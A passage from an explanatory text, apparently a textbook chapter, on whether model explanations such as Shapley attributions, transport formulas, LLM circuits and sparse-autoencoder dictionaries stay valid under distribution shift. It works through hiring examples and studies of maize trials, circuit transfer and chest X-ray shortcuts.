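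Mougan, Broelemann and colleagues (2023), in *Explanation Shift*, propose monitoring attributions for signs that a model is meeting unfamiliar data. In one of their examples, the model adds two inputs. In training, the first input lies between 0 and 1 and the second between 1 and 2, and in the new data these ranges are swapped. The distribution of predictions stays the same, but the attributions change if they are still measured against the training averages. If we recompute the averages on the new data, each input again lies within half a unit of its own average, and the attributions have the same distribution as before. A monitor therefore needs the training averages, even though an explanation for a current applicant usually needs the new ones.

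A model's average prediction may also change. *ShapShift* (2026) divides that change among shifts in the make-up of subgroups, for example to explain why a loan model's average prediction has risen. For neural networks, it first approximates the network with decision trees, so the result also depends on how good the approximation is.

### A retrained network

If the company retrains its network on many more records from the same world, it will get the same weights, because only one linear predictor has the smallest error. But the form's boxes for a degree and a graduation year always agree, so one training run might produce a network that uses the first box and another run a network that uses the second. An explanation carries over to a retrained network only if the data determine the function wherever the explanation evaluates it.

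In *The Impact of Stochasticity on the Rashomon Effect in Machine Learning*, Apicella, Isgrò and colleagues (2026) trained 100 networks for each of 80 combinations of dataset, batch size and source of randomness. They compared the features that four attribution methods ranked highest for pairs of about equally accurate networks that gave the same answer for an input. The rankings could differ even though the answers agreed. On tabular data, varying the starting weights generally led to the least overlap, while the source of randomness made less difference on images. They caution that low overlap doesn't prove that two networks work differently inside.

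Changing the type of model can matter more. Thackshanaramana (2026), in *Hypothesis Class Determines Explanation*, compared Shapley values for pairs of models that predicted the same class, in 93,510 comparisons across 24 datasets. In 35.4% of the comparisons, the rank correlation between the two models' attributions was below 0.5. Agreement was lower between tree-based and linear models than between models of the same type. Thackshanaramana concludes that models with equivalent predictions can have different explanations, where "equivalent" means only that the class labels match. Two such models can still give the same input different scores and respond differently when it changes. If they computed the same function everywhere, their interventional Shapley values would agree for any given reference distribution, whatever their type.

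Claims about components inside a network are harder to carry over, because an attention head in one network doesn't automatically correspond to a head in another. *Toward a Theory of Generalizability in LLM Mechanistic Interpretability Research* (2025) argues that researchers must first decide what would make two circuits the same. In *Quantifying LLM Attention-Head Stability*, Bali, Stanley and colleagues (2026) compared repeated training runs of the same language model designs. Heads in the middle layers were the least stable, while the residual stream, the running total that every layer reads and adds to, was comparatively stable. Weight decay, which discourages large weights during training, made the heads considerably more stable.

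Companies retrain their networks for many reasons, including changes in how applicants behave after acting on earlier explanations. The safest course is to generate a new explanation from the retrained network.

### A changed system around the network

Suppose the company's software starts capping code activity at 2 before passing it to the network. The network hasn't changed, but it now receives Dana's code activity of 3 as 2. Her score falls from 2 to 1.5, and writing more code would not raise it. The company is now using $f(q(x))$, where $q$ is the preprocessing step, and a correct explanation of $f$ can be wrong about $f(q(x))$.

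Hwang, Bell and colleagues (2025), in *SHAP-based Explanations are Sensitive to Feature Representation*, kept an income classifier fixed and grouped people's ages into 12 ranges. For one person, age fell from first to fifth in importance. Drops of three to five places were common where age had ranked first, and merging racial categories could reduce the importance of race to almost nothing. A lender could exploit this to hide its use of a protected attribute.

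Patel (2026), in *When Feature Representation Changes Local Explanations*, clarifies what such experiments measure. For KernelSHAP, a sampling method for interventional Shapley values, explaining the combined system is exactly the same as explaining the original model on altered data:

$$\phi(f \circ q,\; x,\; B) = \phi(f,\; q(x),\; q(B))$$

Here $B$ is the set of reference rows. Part of the change in the explanation may therefore be a correct response to a changed input. Patel replaced ages with the midpoints of 3, 5 or 10 bins and explained a frozen model's predictions for 120 people. At most 5.8% of the predicted classes changed. Yet for 45% to 94% of people, depending on the binning, the class stayed the same while the attribution to age changed by more than it did in 95% of reruns of KernelSHAP with another random seed. A change of that size need not matter to anyone reading the explanation.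 The ranking of features hardly changed, whereas Hwang and colleagues found drops with other data and another type of model. With LIME, the change in age's raw attribution exceeded LIME's own noise in only two of six conditions.

Retrieval creates a similar problem. If a chatbot looks up documents before answering, rewording the question may change which documents the network receives. An experiment that keeps the documents fixed measures only the direct effect of the wording, not the effect of retrieving different documents. The company can measure the whole effect by rewording the question before retrieval and recording the final output.

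Human review is harder to test. A recruiter who sees both the score and the form may already discount public code. If so, half a point from code activity won't have the same effect on the decision as half a point from training. The company can't test this by showing the same recruiter two versions of a form, because the recruiter would remember the first. It would have to randomly assign recruiters to different versions and compare their decisions.

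### A concept that appears differently in the input

A form records a real quantity only indirectly. Suppose that, after deployment, applicants do half of their public coding on a platform that the form doesn't count. The form then records $0.5E$. Raising the recorded value by one unit still adds 0.5 to the score, but one more unit of real code activity adds only 0.25.

This kind of change is easy to miss with text and images. In the notation of concept effects, the function $g$ that turns concepts into an input has changed while $f$ has not. For example, applicants may start to describe their projects in new jargon, or use a language model that makes every statement sound alike. The old concept effect carries over only if the network responds to the new expressions as it did to the old ones. The company can test this by editing statements from current applicants, if the editor knows how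 these applicants would express the change.

Findings about internal components can depend on wording as well. *Certified Circuits* (2026) describes earlier work in which a method for finding circuits returned markedly different ones after researchers paraphrased the prompts that defined the behaviour. Joshi and colleagues mention edits to language models that failed on paraphrased prompts. They attribute such failures to unexamined assumptions about transportability, the theory of when a causal conclusion from one setting can be computed for another. They leave to future research whether the theory can predict which prompts an edit will work on.

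### From scores to skill

To support a claim about skill, the company needs reasons to believe that what it learned about people in one setting also holds in another, and rerunning the network can't provide them. Pearl and Bareinboim (2014), in *External Validity*, complain that the literature on this problem consists mostly of "threats", accounts of what might go wrong. They want researchers to state the assumptions that would justify a transfer, and suspect that few do so because stating an assumption exposes them to criticism.

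They express these assumptions in a selection diagram. This is a causal diagram that both settings share, with an extra node $S$ pointing to each variable whose mechanism may differ between them. The mechanism is the variable's equation together with the distribution of its noise. If only the way people publish code may differ, the applicant diagram becomes

$$C \rightarrow Y \rightarrow E \leftarrow S.$$

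As before, the missing arrows represent the strong assumptions. Omitting an arrow from $S$ to $Y$ assumes that training builds skill in the same way in both settings.

Bareinboim and Pearl (2013) prove in *A General Algorithm for Deciding Transportability of Experimental Results* that the joint effect of all of a variable's direct causes carries over whenever no $S$ node points to that variable. Rerunning a fixed network on new forms is a special case. The prediction is the only variable for which the company can be sure this condition holds, because it runs the same program.

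The company can test part of a diagram against its records. The diagram above implies that training and code activity are unrelated among people with the same skill, which the company can check. But the records would look the same if publishing code built skill, so passing this test doesn't rule out that possibility.

### When reweighting works

Bareinboim and Pearl's standard example is a randomized trial in Los Angeles that measures the effect of a treatment $X$ on an outcome $Y$ in each age group $Z$. Researchers want the effect in New York, where they have records but no experiment. If the cities differ only in their age distributions, so that $S$ points only to age, the answer is

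$$P^*(y \mid do(x)) = \sum_z P(y \mid do(x), z)\,P^*(z),$$

where the asterisk marks New York. This is a transport formula. It combines the age-specific effects from the trial with New York's ages. Suppose the treatment raises the chance of recovery by 0.1 for young people and 0.4 for old people, and that young people make up 80% of Los Angeles and 30% of New York. The effect is then 0.16 in Los Angeles and 0.31 in New York, by the same arithmetic as for the junior and senior applicants.

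Now suppose that neither study recorded age and $Z$ is language skill, which affects neither the treatment nor the outcome. In Los Angeles, all the young people and none of the old people are fluent, so the trial finds effects of 0.1 for fluent people and 0.4 for the rest. New York has the same age distribution as Los Angeles, but many of its young people are not fluent, and only 30% of its population is fluent. Reweighting by fluency gives 0.31 again, but the true effect is 0.16 because age determines how people respond and 80% of New Yorkers are young.

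The records can look the same in both cases, so researchers need to know what causes what to decide whether to reweight. A company could make the same mistake by reweighting the results of a training experiment by job title, if titles merely reflect experience and the same title reflects different experience in different places.

Pearl (2012), in *The Do-Calculus Revisited*, adds a case in which $Z$ lies between the treatment and the outcome and the settings differ in how $Z$ responds to the treatment:

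$$P^*(y \mid do(x)) = \sum_z P(y \mid x, z)\,P^*(z \mid x)$$

This formula applies to the effect of real training on the score. In the original setting, a unit of training adds 1 to the score, half directly and half through code activity. If the form records only half of people's code activity, applicants with training $c$ have an average recorded activity of $0.5c$. Their average score is $0.5c + 0.5 \times 0.5c = 0.75c$, so a unit of training now adds 0.75. The company can calculate this from the network and the new forms alone, provided that nothing confounds training and code activity.

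Sometimes no transport formula exists. Suppose a hidden trait leads people to take a treatment and also changes how the treatment affects them, and $S$ points to the outcome. Bareinboim and Pearl construct two models of this case that agree on all the records from both settings and on every experiment in the first. Yet treating everyone in the new setting gives half of them a good outcome in one model and all of them a good outcome in the other. Nobody could tell which model was right without a new experiment or further assumptions. Bareinboim and Pearl's algorithm finds a transport formula whenever the diagram allows one, but researchers have to supply the diagram.

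### When the best predictor changes

Suppose people in the deployment setting publish code for more reasons that have nothing to do with skill, and the variance of $N_E$ rises from 1 to 3. Training still indicates skill with an error variance of 1, while code activity now does so with an error variance of 3. The best predictor weights each in proportion to the inverse of its variance, so the weights are in the ratio 1 to 1/3:

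$$f^*(C, E) = 0.75\,C + 0.25\,E$$

The company's old network still computes $0.5C + 0.5E$. Its mean squared error doubles from 0.5 to 1, while the new predictor would have an error of 0.75.

| Quantity | Original setting | Deployment |
|---|---|---|
| Change in the old network's score per unit of code activity | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Difference in average skill per unit of code activity, among people with equal training | 0.5 | 0.25 |
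| Effect of code activity on skill | 0 | 0 |
| Effect of training on skill | 1 | 1 |

The old explanation still describes the old network, so an auditor can keep relying on it. But a scientist who used it to learn how strongly code activity is associated with skill would now overestimate the association by a factor of two. The causal effects on skill are unchanged, since the shift affected only how people publish code.

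The company might notice this shift because the variance of code activity rises from 3 to 5. But it could not detect a shift to the second world, in which publishing code builds skill, from the forms, the scores or the measured skills.

### Predictors designed to be stable

A company that expects such shifts can build a predictor that avoids the unreliable mechanism. Subbaswamy, Schulam and Saria (2019), in *Preventing Failures Due to Dataset Shift*, call a predictor stable if it doesn't depend on the $S$ nodes. For the applicants, the company can drop code activity and use $f(C) = C$. If $v$ is the variance of $N_E$, the old network's mean squared error is $0.25 + 0.25v$, while the stable predictor's is always 1. The old network is better only when $v$ is below 3.

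Dropping inputs can waste useful information. In Subbaswamy and colleagues' example, a hospital wants to diagnose lung cancer from chest pain and aspirin use. Cancer causes chest pain, and aspirin relieves it. Smoking, which the hospital doesn't record, causes cancer and also leads doctors to prescribe aspirin, but prescribing habits vary between hospitals. A predictor that uses aspirin will depend on those habits, and so will one that uses only chest pain, because aspirin affects the pain. To get a stable predictor by dropping inputs, the hospital would have to drop both and give every patient the same risk.

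Subbaswamy and colleagues instead predict as if someone had set each patient's aspirin use from outside:

$$P(\text{cancer} \mid \text{pain}, do(\text{aspirin})) \propto P(\text{cancer})\,P(\text{pain} \mid \text{cancer}, \text{aspirin})$$

Neither factor on the right depends on who gets aspirin, so the predictor can use both recorded facts and remain stable. This approach provably works in every case where dropping inputs does, and in some where it doesn't. Under further conditions, it also has the smallest possible worst-case error across all settings the diagram allows.

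In simulations, ordinary regression predicted better near the training settings and much worse far from them. On real data, Subbaswamy and colleagues predicted bike rentals in one season from a model trained on the other three, using a causal diagram they had guessed. Their method had the lowest error of the four they compared in three of eight tests, but did worse than ordinary regression in four, once by a wide margin (54.8 against 47.7). Anchor regression, which protects only against shifts of limited size, did best or tied for best in the other five. The guarantee of stability depends on the diagram being correct, and protecting against arbitrarily large shifts makes predictions less accurate if the actual shifts are small.

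An explanation of a stable predictor is more likely to keep describing the data, but the inputs it highlights, such as chest pain, may not cause the outcome.

### Does robustness require a causal model?

In *Robust agents learn causal world models*, Richens and Everitt (2024) measure the regret of an agent (any decision-maker), which is how far its expected payoff falls short of the best possible. They prove that if regret is small under a large enough set of shifts, the agent's decisions contain enough information to reconstruct an approximate causal model of everything that affects the payoff. The approximation becomes exact as regret goes to zero. This result seems to support the inference that a system that performs well under many shifts understands causes, and that its explanations describe the world.

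The proof looks for the points at which the agent changes its decision. For a simplified version, suppose interviewing a skilled applicant is worth $+1$, interviewing an unskilled one is worth $-1$, and not interviewing is worth 0. Training everyone would make an unknown share $r$ of applicants skilled. We tell the agent that with probability $p$ everyone was trained, and otherwise everyone was made unskilled. The expected value of an interview is

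$$p(2r - 1) - (1 - p) = 2pr - 1,$$

so the best decision changes at $p = 1/(2r)$. If the agent starts interviewing at $p = 0.625$, then $r = 0.8$. We have learned an effect of training on skill by watching only the agent's decisions.

The theorem makes several assumptions:

- The decision doesn't affect the variables that determine the payoff. This is true of a pure prediction, but not of a robot's actions.
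- The best decision depends on the environment, so at least some shifts call for a different one.
- The agent does well under all mixtures of local interventions on all the relevant variables, including ones it can't observe. A local intervention changes a variable by a rule that depends only on that variable, such as adding 2 to it.
- The agent knows which shift has occurred. This makes its task easier, so the theorem also covers agents that succeed without being told.
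- The environment is not one of a few finely tuned exceptions, such as one in which a variable changes the spread of payoffs but never their average.

The company's network doesn't qualify. Its error doubles when the noise in code activity changes, and it can't receive information about a shift. Richens and Everitt point out that records of inputs and outcomes generally don't reveal which causes which, so a system trained only on such records can't achieve the required robustness without further assumptions. Passing tests on a few shifts isn't enough either. Richens and Everitt expect agents that are robust to fewer shifts to have learned part of the causal model, but the theorem doesn't establish which part.

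Even if an agent were perfect, an explanation of one of its predictions wouldn't necessarily be true of the world. An agent that knew the applicant equations exactly would still predict $0.5C + 0.5E$ in the original setting, because that is the best prediction. Ben's code activity would still get an interventional Shapley value of 1.0, even though it has no effect on his skill. The agent's causal knowledge would show in how its predictions changed from one shift to another, which an attribution for one prediction in one setting doesn't capture.

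Later theorems cover other kinds of agents but don't close this gap. *General agents contain world models* (2025) shows how to recover an environment's dynamics from the behaviour of an agent that can pursue many goals in it. An agent that looks only one step ahead need not have learned those dynamics. *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (Cifuentes, 2026) extends the result to agents that act partly at random and can't observe everything.

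### Assumptions and tests

The company can check most of the assumptions behind the four extensions before relying on them. The next section covers how well explanations have held up when researchers have run such checks.

| Extension | What it assumes | How to test it |
|---|---|---|
| Same network, one new applicant | The weights are unchanged | Rerun the network on the new form |
| Same network, averages and attributions | The mix of applicants and the reference distribution are unchanged | Recompute them on deployment forms |
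| Retrained network | The data lead to the same function wherever the explanation evaluates it | Retrain with several random seeds and repeat the explanation |
| New preprocessing or retrieval | The added steps pass the change on unaltered | Make the change at the start of the process and compare final outputs |
| Human review | Reviewers treat every source of a higher score alike | Give different versions of a form to randomly chosen reviewers |
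| Concept expressed differently | The network responds alike to old and new expressions | Edit current inputs and compare the effects with the old ones |
| Association with the outcome | Inputs and outcome are related as before | Measure outcomes for a sample of deployment cases |
| Effect on the outcome | The selection diagram is correct and allows a transfer | Check the independences it implies, then run an experiment in the new setting |

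## Checking an explanation on deployment data

Any two samples give slightly different results, even when nothing has changed between them. To find out whether an explanation has carried over, the company therefore needs a measure of chance variation as well as new data. The check has five steps:

1. Before looking at the new data, write down the explanation, how to compute it, and how to measure agreement.
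2. Collect data from the new setting, or from a later period.
3. Recompute the explanation on the new data and compare it with the old one, or keep the old one and test what it predicts about the new data.
4. Make the same comparison between samples from the original setting. The largest gap that chance plausibly produces there is the noise floor.
5. Conclude that the explanation has changed only if the gap exceeds the noise floor.

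Suppose the explanation is that, among applicants with equal training, one more unit of code activity goes with 0.5 more skill. The company estimates this by measuring the skill of 100 people. If it measured another 100 people in the same setting, the two estimates would differ by less than about 0.14 in 19 cases out of 20. After the shift, when people publish code for more reasons unrelated to skill, the true figure is 0.25. The company could usually detect a drop of this size with samples of 100. With samples of 25, chance alone produces gaps of up to 0.28, so a gap of 0.25 wouldn't show whether the explanation still held.

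### Maize trials over ten years

Shabani Nia and Karkehabadi (2026), in *Measurable Does Not Imply Transportable*, ran a check of this kind on maize field trials. Their data cover about 270 environments (a location in a particular year), which they described with 16 concepts such as heat at flowering and water during grain filling. They used these concepts to explain the average yield in each environment and how much yields there differed between genetically different hybrids. They measured that difference as the slope of yield along the main axis of genetic variation.

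Each explanation is a list of 16 signed numbers. The signs come from a linear regression, and the weights for how much each concept matters are Shapley values from XGBoost, a model built from decision trees. The signs reflect how yields varied with naturally occurring weather, so the explanation is not interventional, and it doesn't explain a neural network. The audit is still useful here because it follows the whole procedure, including a final test year for which the researchers fixed their definitions in advance.

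They built each explanation from five years of data and compared it with one computed from the next year alone. They measured agreement by the cosine between the two lists, which is 1 when the lists are proportional, 0 when they are unrelated and negative when they mostly point in opposite directions. For comparison, the best weights for the applicants before and after the shift, (0.5, 0.5) and (0.75, 0.25), have a cosine of 0.89, even though the weight on code activity halved.

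| Test | Average | Difference between hybrids |
|---|---|---|
| Yield, five forward tests, median | 0.83 | 0.30 |
| Yield, five forward tests, range | 0.736 to 0.962 | 0.006 to 0.822 |
| Yield, locked test on 2024 | 0.81 | 0.27 |
| Yield, environments split at random, median | 0.79 | 0.51 |
| Grain moisture, forward tests, median | 0.91 | 0.86 |

The explanation of average yield carried over every year. Before the 2024 test, Shabani Nia and Karkehabadi forecast a cosine of 0.831, with an 80% interval from 0.755 to 0.942. The result was 0.811, which is inside the interval. The explanation of differences between hybrids carried over well in 2019 but hardly at all in 2020.

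Measurement noise does not explain why the explanation carried over better to some years than to others. To measure reliability, the researchers split the hybrids in each environment into two halves and correlated the slopes from each half. This correlation was only 0.352 in 2019, the year the explanation carried over best, and 0.798 in 2020, the year it carried over worst. They also resampled the data within a fixed context and recomputed the explanation. For the tests on 2020 to 2023, past and future explanations differed far more than these repeats did. The repeats had cosines of 0.77 to 0.95 with each other, while the cosine between past and future explanations was between 0.01 and 0.36.

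That doesn't establish that maize responded differently to the weather. A single year contains few environments (22 in the 2024 test), and the researchers estimated 16 correlated concepts from them. They acknowledge that estimation error, refitting the model and a change in the mix of conditions could all contribute. Past samples with as few environments as one new year would give a better noise floor.

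The random splits show why step 2 requires really new data. They put environments from the same years in both training and test sets, which made the explanation of hybrid differences look much more stable than it was (0.51 instead of 0.30).

Even for average yield, where the old explanation succeeded, a breeder could rely on it for the general picture but not for deciding which concept to act on. In 2024, 14 of the 16 concepts had the expected sign, including heat at flowering, which again went with lower yields. But water during grain filling, which the researchers expected to go with lower yields, had a strong positive weight of 0.892. Only three of the five most important concepts stayed in the top five, and the rank correlation of importance was 0.39.

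### Circuits on reworded prompts

If the network hasn't changed, a researcher can test the old explanation directly. Rai, Geva and Yao (2026) did this in *Data-Driven Circuit Discovery for Interpretability of Language Models*, using circuits in GPT-2 Small, Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen2.5-7B. They wrote 32 variants of four tasks, such as adding numbers or completing the sentence about Mary and John. Variants might differ in grammar, the number of people, or the use of single letters instead of names. For each variant, they found a circuit from 600 prompts by keeping the 5% of connections with the largest estimated effects, then tested it on 200 other prompts.

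Their faithfulness score is the circuit's effect divided by the full model's effect:

$$\text{faithfulness} = \frac{m(C) - m(\varnothing)}{m(G) - m(\varnothing)}$$

Here $m$ is how strongly the output favours the right answer over the wrong one, $G$ is the full model, $C$ is the circuit, and $\varnothing$ is the model with every connection ablated. A score of 1 means that the circuit's output favours the right answer as strongly as the full model's does.

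To get a noise floor, they drew two random resamples of a variant's test prompts, scored the same circuit on both, and repeated this 2,000 times. The floor is the score difference that only 5% of repeats exceeded. Its median across variants was 5.6 percentage points. They counted a circuit as failing to transfer if it scored below the new variant's own circuit by more than the larger of the two variants' floors.

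Circuits transferred in both directions for 43 of the 136 pairs of variants, in one direction for 86 and in neither for 7. One task lists objects in boxes and asks what a particular box contains. In Qwen, the circuit for questions about the first object scored 0.27 on questions about the eighth, compared with 0.93 for the eighth's own circuit. The circuit for the eighth object scored 1.22 on questions about the first, better than the 0.80 scored by the first's own circuit. In the Mary and John task, circuits failed to transfer in either direction between the version with names and the version with letters, in all three models.

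These counts are approximate. The noise floor keeps the circuit fixed, so it leaves out the variation from finding a circuit with different prompts. Even circuits found from two halves of the same variant's prompts had an overlap of only 0.58 (connections in both, divided by connections in either). On the other hand, the criterion counts overshooting as a successful transfer. In Qwen, the circuit for lists of eight objects passed on lists of two with a score of 1.98, nearly double the full model's effect. One of the seven double failures was also narrow, with a shortfall of 5.9 points against a floor of 5.3.

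Overlap was a poor substitute for running the test. Median overlap was 0.54 for pairs that transferred both ways, 0.55 for pairs that transferred one way, and 0.45 for pairs that failed both ways. One reason is that two circuits can contain different connections and both work, as in the toy network with five equally good circuits.

A good score on the original prompts does not reveal these failures. Rai and colleagues mixed addition prompts with prompts from the task about boxes and found a single circuit for both in Llama. It scored 0.92 on addition and 0.70 on boxes. But the circuit found on addition alone scored −0.17 on boxes, and the one found on boxes alone scored 0.12 on addition. The mixed circuit contained parts of each. A researcher who saw only its scores could mistake two mechanisms for one, and would not know which mechanism each prompt used.

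The proposed remedy is to group prompts by which connections seem to matter for each, then find a circuit for each group. This mostly separated the two variants in all seven cases of double failure. For the other pairs, it did not consistently beat random grouping, so the groups are best treated as guesses to test.

### One prompt's circuit on another prompt

*Demystifying Variance in Circuit Discovery of LLMs* (Wu, Tonin and Cevher, 2026) compares circuits for individual prompts. In GPT-2 small, the circuits for choosing a singular or plural verb fell into two groups by sentence template, with almost no overlap between the groups. A model trained to have few nonzero weights, which tends to make circuits smaller, still did not use one circuit for every template. Wu and colleagues doubt that anyone can find a complete circuit for a task, since people can phrase it in endless ways.

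In the most striking example, the circuit for "The senators like to watch television shows and" is applied to "The teachers the parent". The full model gives the right verb form for the second prompt 0.120 more probability than the wrong one, and the second prompt's own circuit gives it 0.072 more. The first prompt's circuit reverses the preference, giving the right form 0.224 less probability than the wrong one.

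The borrowed circuit may do very little, rather than push the model in the wrong direction as Wu and colleagues conclude. In this test, every connection outside the circuit keeps its value from an altered prompt, "The teachers the parents", which calls for the other verb form. An empty circuit would reproduce the model's answer to the altered prompt, which probably also has a negative score. The example doesn't include this baseline, so we can't tell whether the borrowed circuit is harmful or just useless. Either way, someone who relied on it would predict the wrong verb. The failure occurred in only one direction, since the second prompt's circuit kept a difference of 0.257 on the first prompt, compared with 0.353 for the full model.

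Faithfulness scores for single prompts can also mislead when the full model's effect is close to zero. Wu and colleagues trace most of the absurdly bad scores to such prompts. Suppose the full model's effects on two prompts are 1 and 0.01, and the circuit's are 0.9 and −0.09. The circuit is off by 0.1 both times, but its faithfulness is 0.9 on the first prompt and −9 on the second, for an average of about −4. Dividing the circuit's total effect by the model's total effect gives $0.81/1.01 \approx 0.8$, which describes the circuit more fairly. Rai and colleagues similarly had to drop one pair of variants because a tiny denominator had produced a noise floor of 122 points.

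Better search methods can also lower the noise. The standard method applies integrated gradients to each connection, multiplying the average gradient between the altered and original prompts by the total change in activation. Wu and colleagues instead multiply the gradient at each step by the change in activation during that step. When they drew four samples of 1,000 prompts from the same source, their circuits overlapped across samples at least as much as the standard method's, but were not consistently more faithful.

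### Dictionaries that no longer fit

The features of a sparse autoencoder are directions learned from a sample of text, together called its dictionary. On unfamiliar text, the activations may vary along other directions. Lim, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Geometry-Adaptive Explainer for Faithful Dictionary-Based Interpretability under Distribution Shift*, measure the mismatch as

$$\Delta = \lVert \Pi_{\text{new}} - \Pi_{\text{dict}} \rVert_F,$$

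where $\Pi_{\text{new}}$ projects onto the main directions of the new activations, $\Pi_{\text{dict}}$ projects onto the main directions of the dictionary, and the norm is the square root of the sum of squared entries. If the activations lie along one direction and the dictionary's only direction is 30 degrees away, then $\Delta^2 = 2\sin^2 30° = 0.5$. The dictionary then misses $\sin^2 30°$, or a quarter, of the activations' squared length. In general, Lim and colleagues prove that the avoidable loss lies between two multiples of $\Delta^2$, provided that the main directions of the new activations stand out clearly from the rest.

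The repair first rotates the dictionary onto the main directions of the new activations, then adjusts the dictionary's individual directions by regression so that the features reconstruct those activations better. It needs about 2,000 unlabeled activation vectors from the new text and takes under three seconds on GPT-2 Small or Pythia-1.4B. It does not change the part of the tool that decides which features are active.

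To test the result, the researchers removed the 32 features ranked most important in the explanation and measured how far the network's output fell, relative to a normalizing baseline. A larger fall suggests that the explanation includes features that matter. On prompts designed to induce hallucinations in GPT-2 Small, this score rose from 0.74 to 0.96. This test used a transcoder, which is similar to a sparse autoencoder but predicts a layer's output from its input. Across newer web text, financial filings and the hallucination prompts, the repaired dictionaries usually matched or beat dictionaries retrained on far more data. On the larger Llama-3.1-8B, however, the score rose only from 0.789 to 0.794.

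The geometric gap alone is not a reliable measure of faithfulness. On the hallucination prompts, rotation alone reduced the gap $\Delta$ from 7.63 to 0, but the score fell from 0.74 to 0.44. Regression without rotation left most of the gap but raised the score to 0.85. The rotated directions covered the right space but no longer suited how strongly the features fired. Lim and colleagues' main comparisons for language models also lack scores on familiar text, so they show that the repair helps but not how much the shift had lowered the score.

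A repair can change what the features mean. For a prompt that should end in "American", the three leading features in the old dictionary favoured unrelated words over nationalities, by 0.55 in total. After the repair, the same features, firing at the same strengths, favoured nationalities by 1.39. Researchers would need to recheck any labels they had given these features. It is safest to treat a repaired dictionary as a new explanation and test it on data not used in the repair.

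### Using a known mechanism to predict mistakes

When a mechanism fails to carry over to deployment data, the failure seems to count against the explanation, but it can also help predict the network's errors. Huang, Tao and colleagues (2025) use it this way in *Internal Causal Mechanisms Robustly Predict Language Model Out-of-Distribution Behaviors*. If a network normally solves a task by computing a certain variable, it may well be wrong on inputs where it doesn't compute that variable.

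In the Mary and John task, for example, one such variable records whether the answer is the first or the second name. Distributed alignment search had located it in Llama-3-8B-Instruct. To check the network's answer to a new prompt, Huang and colleagues copy the variable's value from the run on that prompt into runs on other prompts that the network is known to answer correctly. If the new prompt's answer is the second name, each of these runs should now output its own second name. The share of runs that do so is the predicted chance that the network's answer to the new prompt is right. This method, which they call counterfactual simulation, requires extra runs but no examples of wrong answers.

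They compared it with the network's own confidence and with probes, which learn from past right and wrong answers. There were five tasks, each with two changes that noticeably lowered accuracy. The score is the chance that a method ranks a random right answer above a random wrong one, so 0.5 is guessing. This table shows one change per task:

| Task and change | Confidence | Probe at end of prompt | Probe on causal variable | Simulation |
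|---|---|---|---|---|
| Is a price within a range? New currency | 0.63 | 0.63 | 0.69 | 0.86 |
| Mary and John, names from another language | 0.77 | 0.61 | 0.81 | 0.997 |
| Recalling facts, new examples in the prompt | 0.74 | 0.86 | 0.92 | 0.93 |
| Multiple-choice exams, distracting text added | 0.77 | 0.69 | 0.69 | 0.81 |
| Following an instruction, reworded | 0.74 | 0.65 | 0.65 | 0.77 |

The confidence column shows the best of the four versions tested. Simulation was best in 8 of the 10 unfamiliar settings. On familiar inputs its advantage was much smaller, and probes beat it on some tasks. In the price task, for example, the probe at the end of the prompt scored 0.96 on familiar inputs but 0.63 after the currency changed.

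The two columns of probes allow a cleaner comparison because they differ only in where the probe is placed. A probe on the causal variable did better on the first three tasks in the table and equally well on the last two. This supports the claim that features the network uses remain informative longer than features that only correlate with correct answers. But much of simulation's lead comes from the extra runs rather than the choice of features.

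The method depends on already knowing the mechanism. Multiple-choice exam questions range from algebra to law, so Huang and colleagues could use only their shared format, and the method predicted correctness only slightly better than the network's confidence did. Their test sets also contained equal numbers of right and wrong answers. With the new currency, the network was still right 91% of the time, so a company that flagged suspicious answers would get many more false alarms than it would expect from the balanced tests.

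### The chest X-ray warning

A correct explanation can show that a model's accuracy won't carry over to new data. Early in the COVID-19 pandemic, researchers reported networks that detected the disease accurately in chest X-rays. In *AI for radiographic COVID-19 detection selects shortcuts over signal*, DeGrave, Janizek and Lee (2020) used explanation methods to show that such networks relied on confounding factors instead of signs of disease. The networks failed in new hospitals. According to a later paper, *Image Embeddings Extracted from CNNs Outperform Other Transfer Learning Approaches*, these factors included side markers, annotations and image borders.

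If most positive X-rays in the training data come from one hospital and most negative ones from another, anything that identifies the hospital also predicts the label. An explanation that the network relies on the image border would still be correct at a new hospital, but the border may no longer indicate disease there. Someone who knows that image borders have nothing to do with lungs can foresee this problem before collecting new data.

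DeGrave and colleagues warn that a network can perform well on data from another hospital without relying on signs of disease, because a shortcut may work there too. Testing accuracy on external data therefore can't fully replace the explanation. To check for a suspected shortcut, researchers need data in which it doesn't predict the disease, for example positive and negative images from the same hospital, or they need to edit out the marker they suspect the network uses and see whether the prediction changes.

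Such edits matter because heat maps alone leave doubt about what a network relies on. *Multi-centre benchmarking of deep learning models for COVID-19 detection in chest x-rays*, a later study, reports that one network's maps highlighted the lower lungs and the edges of the heart, but also tubes, wires and annotations. It describes these only as possible shortcuts. That caution is sensible, because the maps in Clark and colleagues' experiments highlighted watermarks whether or not the classifiers had learned to rely on them.

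### Which explanations carried over

Some detailed explanations carry over and others don't. The explanation of grain moisture held up for differences between hybrids almost as well as for the average, but the explanation of yield held up only for the average. Transfer between circuits also varied by task. All nine pairs of variants for completing a repeated sequence transferred in both directions, compared with 3 of 21 for the Mary and John task.

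The distance between the new data and the old is a better guide. In the task about boxes, Qwen's circuits for neighbouring positions in the list shared more connections than circuits for distant positions, and transfer weakened steadily with distance. Finding the circuit on harder prompts may also help. In Llama, the circuit for sentences with three people scored 0.98 both on those sentences and on sentences with two people. The circuit for sentences with two people scored 0.90 on those sentences and only 0.57 on sentences with three. A researcher who expects varied prompts in use should therefore include difficult ones when looking for the circuit, then score each kind separately so that the average doesn't hide a mixture of mechanisms.

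Huang and colleagues' evidence suggests that it helps for an explanation to be causal, but that this doesn't guarantee it will hold on new inputs. The circuits that failed on reworded prompts also came from methods that estimate the effects of interventions, and those effects were real on the original prompts. The network could also do the task in other ways, but the researchers had no reason to look for them when they used only the original prompts.

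## Advising people who want a different decision

When people act on an explanation, they change the data it has to hold for. This matters most for recourse, which is advice on what to change to get a different decision. A job applicant may spend years following such advice and then find that the company has retrained its network, or that the advice never had anything to do with skill.

Suppose the company now interviews everyone who scores at least 0, and considers people qualified if their skill is at least 0. Mia applies with $C = -1$ and $E = 0$. Her score is −0.5, so the company turns her down. Mia's expected skill, calculated as it was for Dana, is −0.5 with a variance of 1/2, so she has a 24% chance of being qualified.

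### Three kinds of advice

The simplest advice is the nearest accepted input, the changed form discussed earlier in connection with counterfactual explanations. Let $D(x) = 1$ mean that the company interviews someone with form $x$, and let $c$ be the cost of a change. The advice is then

$$\arg\min_{x'} \; c(x, x') \quad \text{subject to} \quad D(x') = 1.$$

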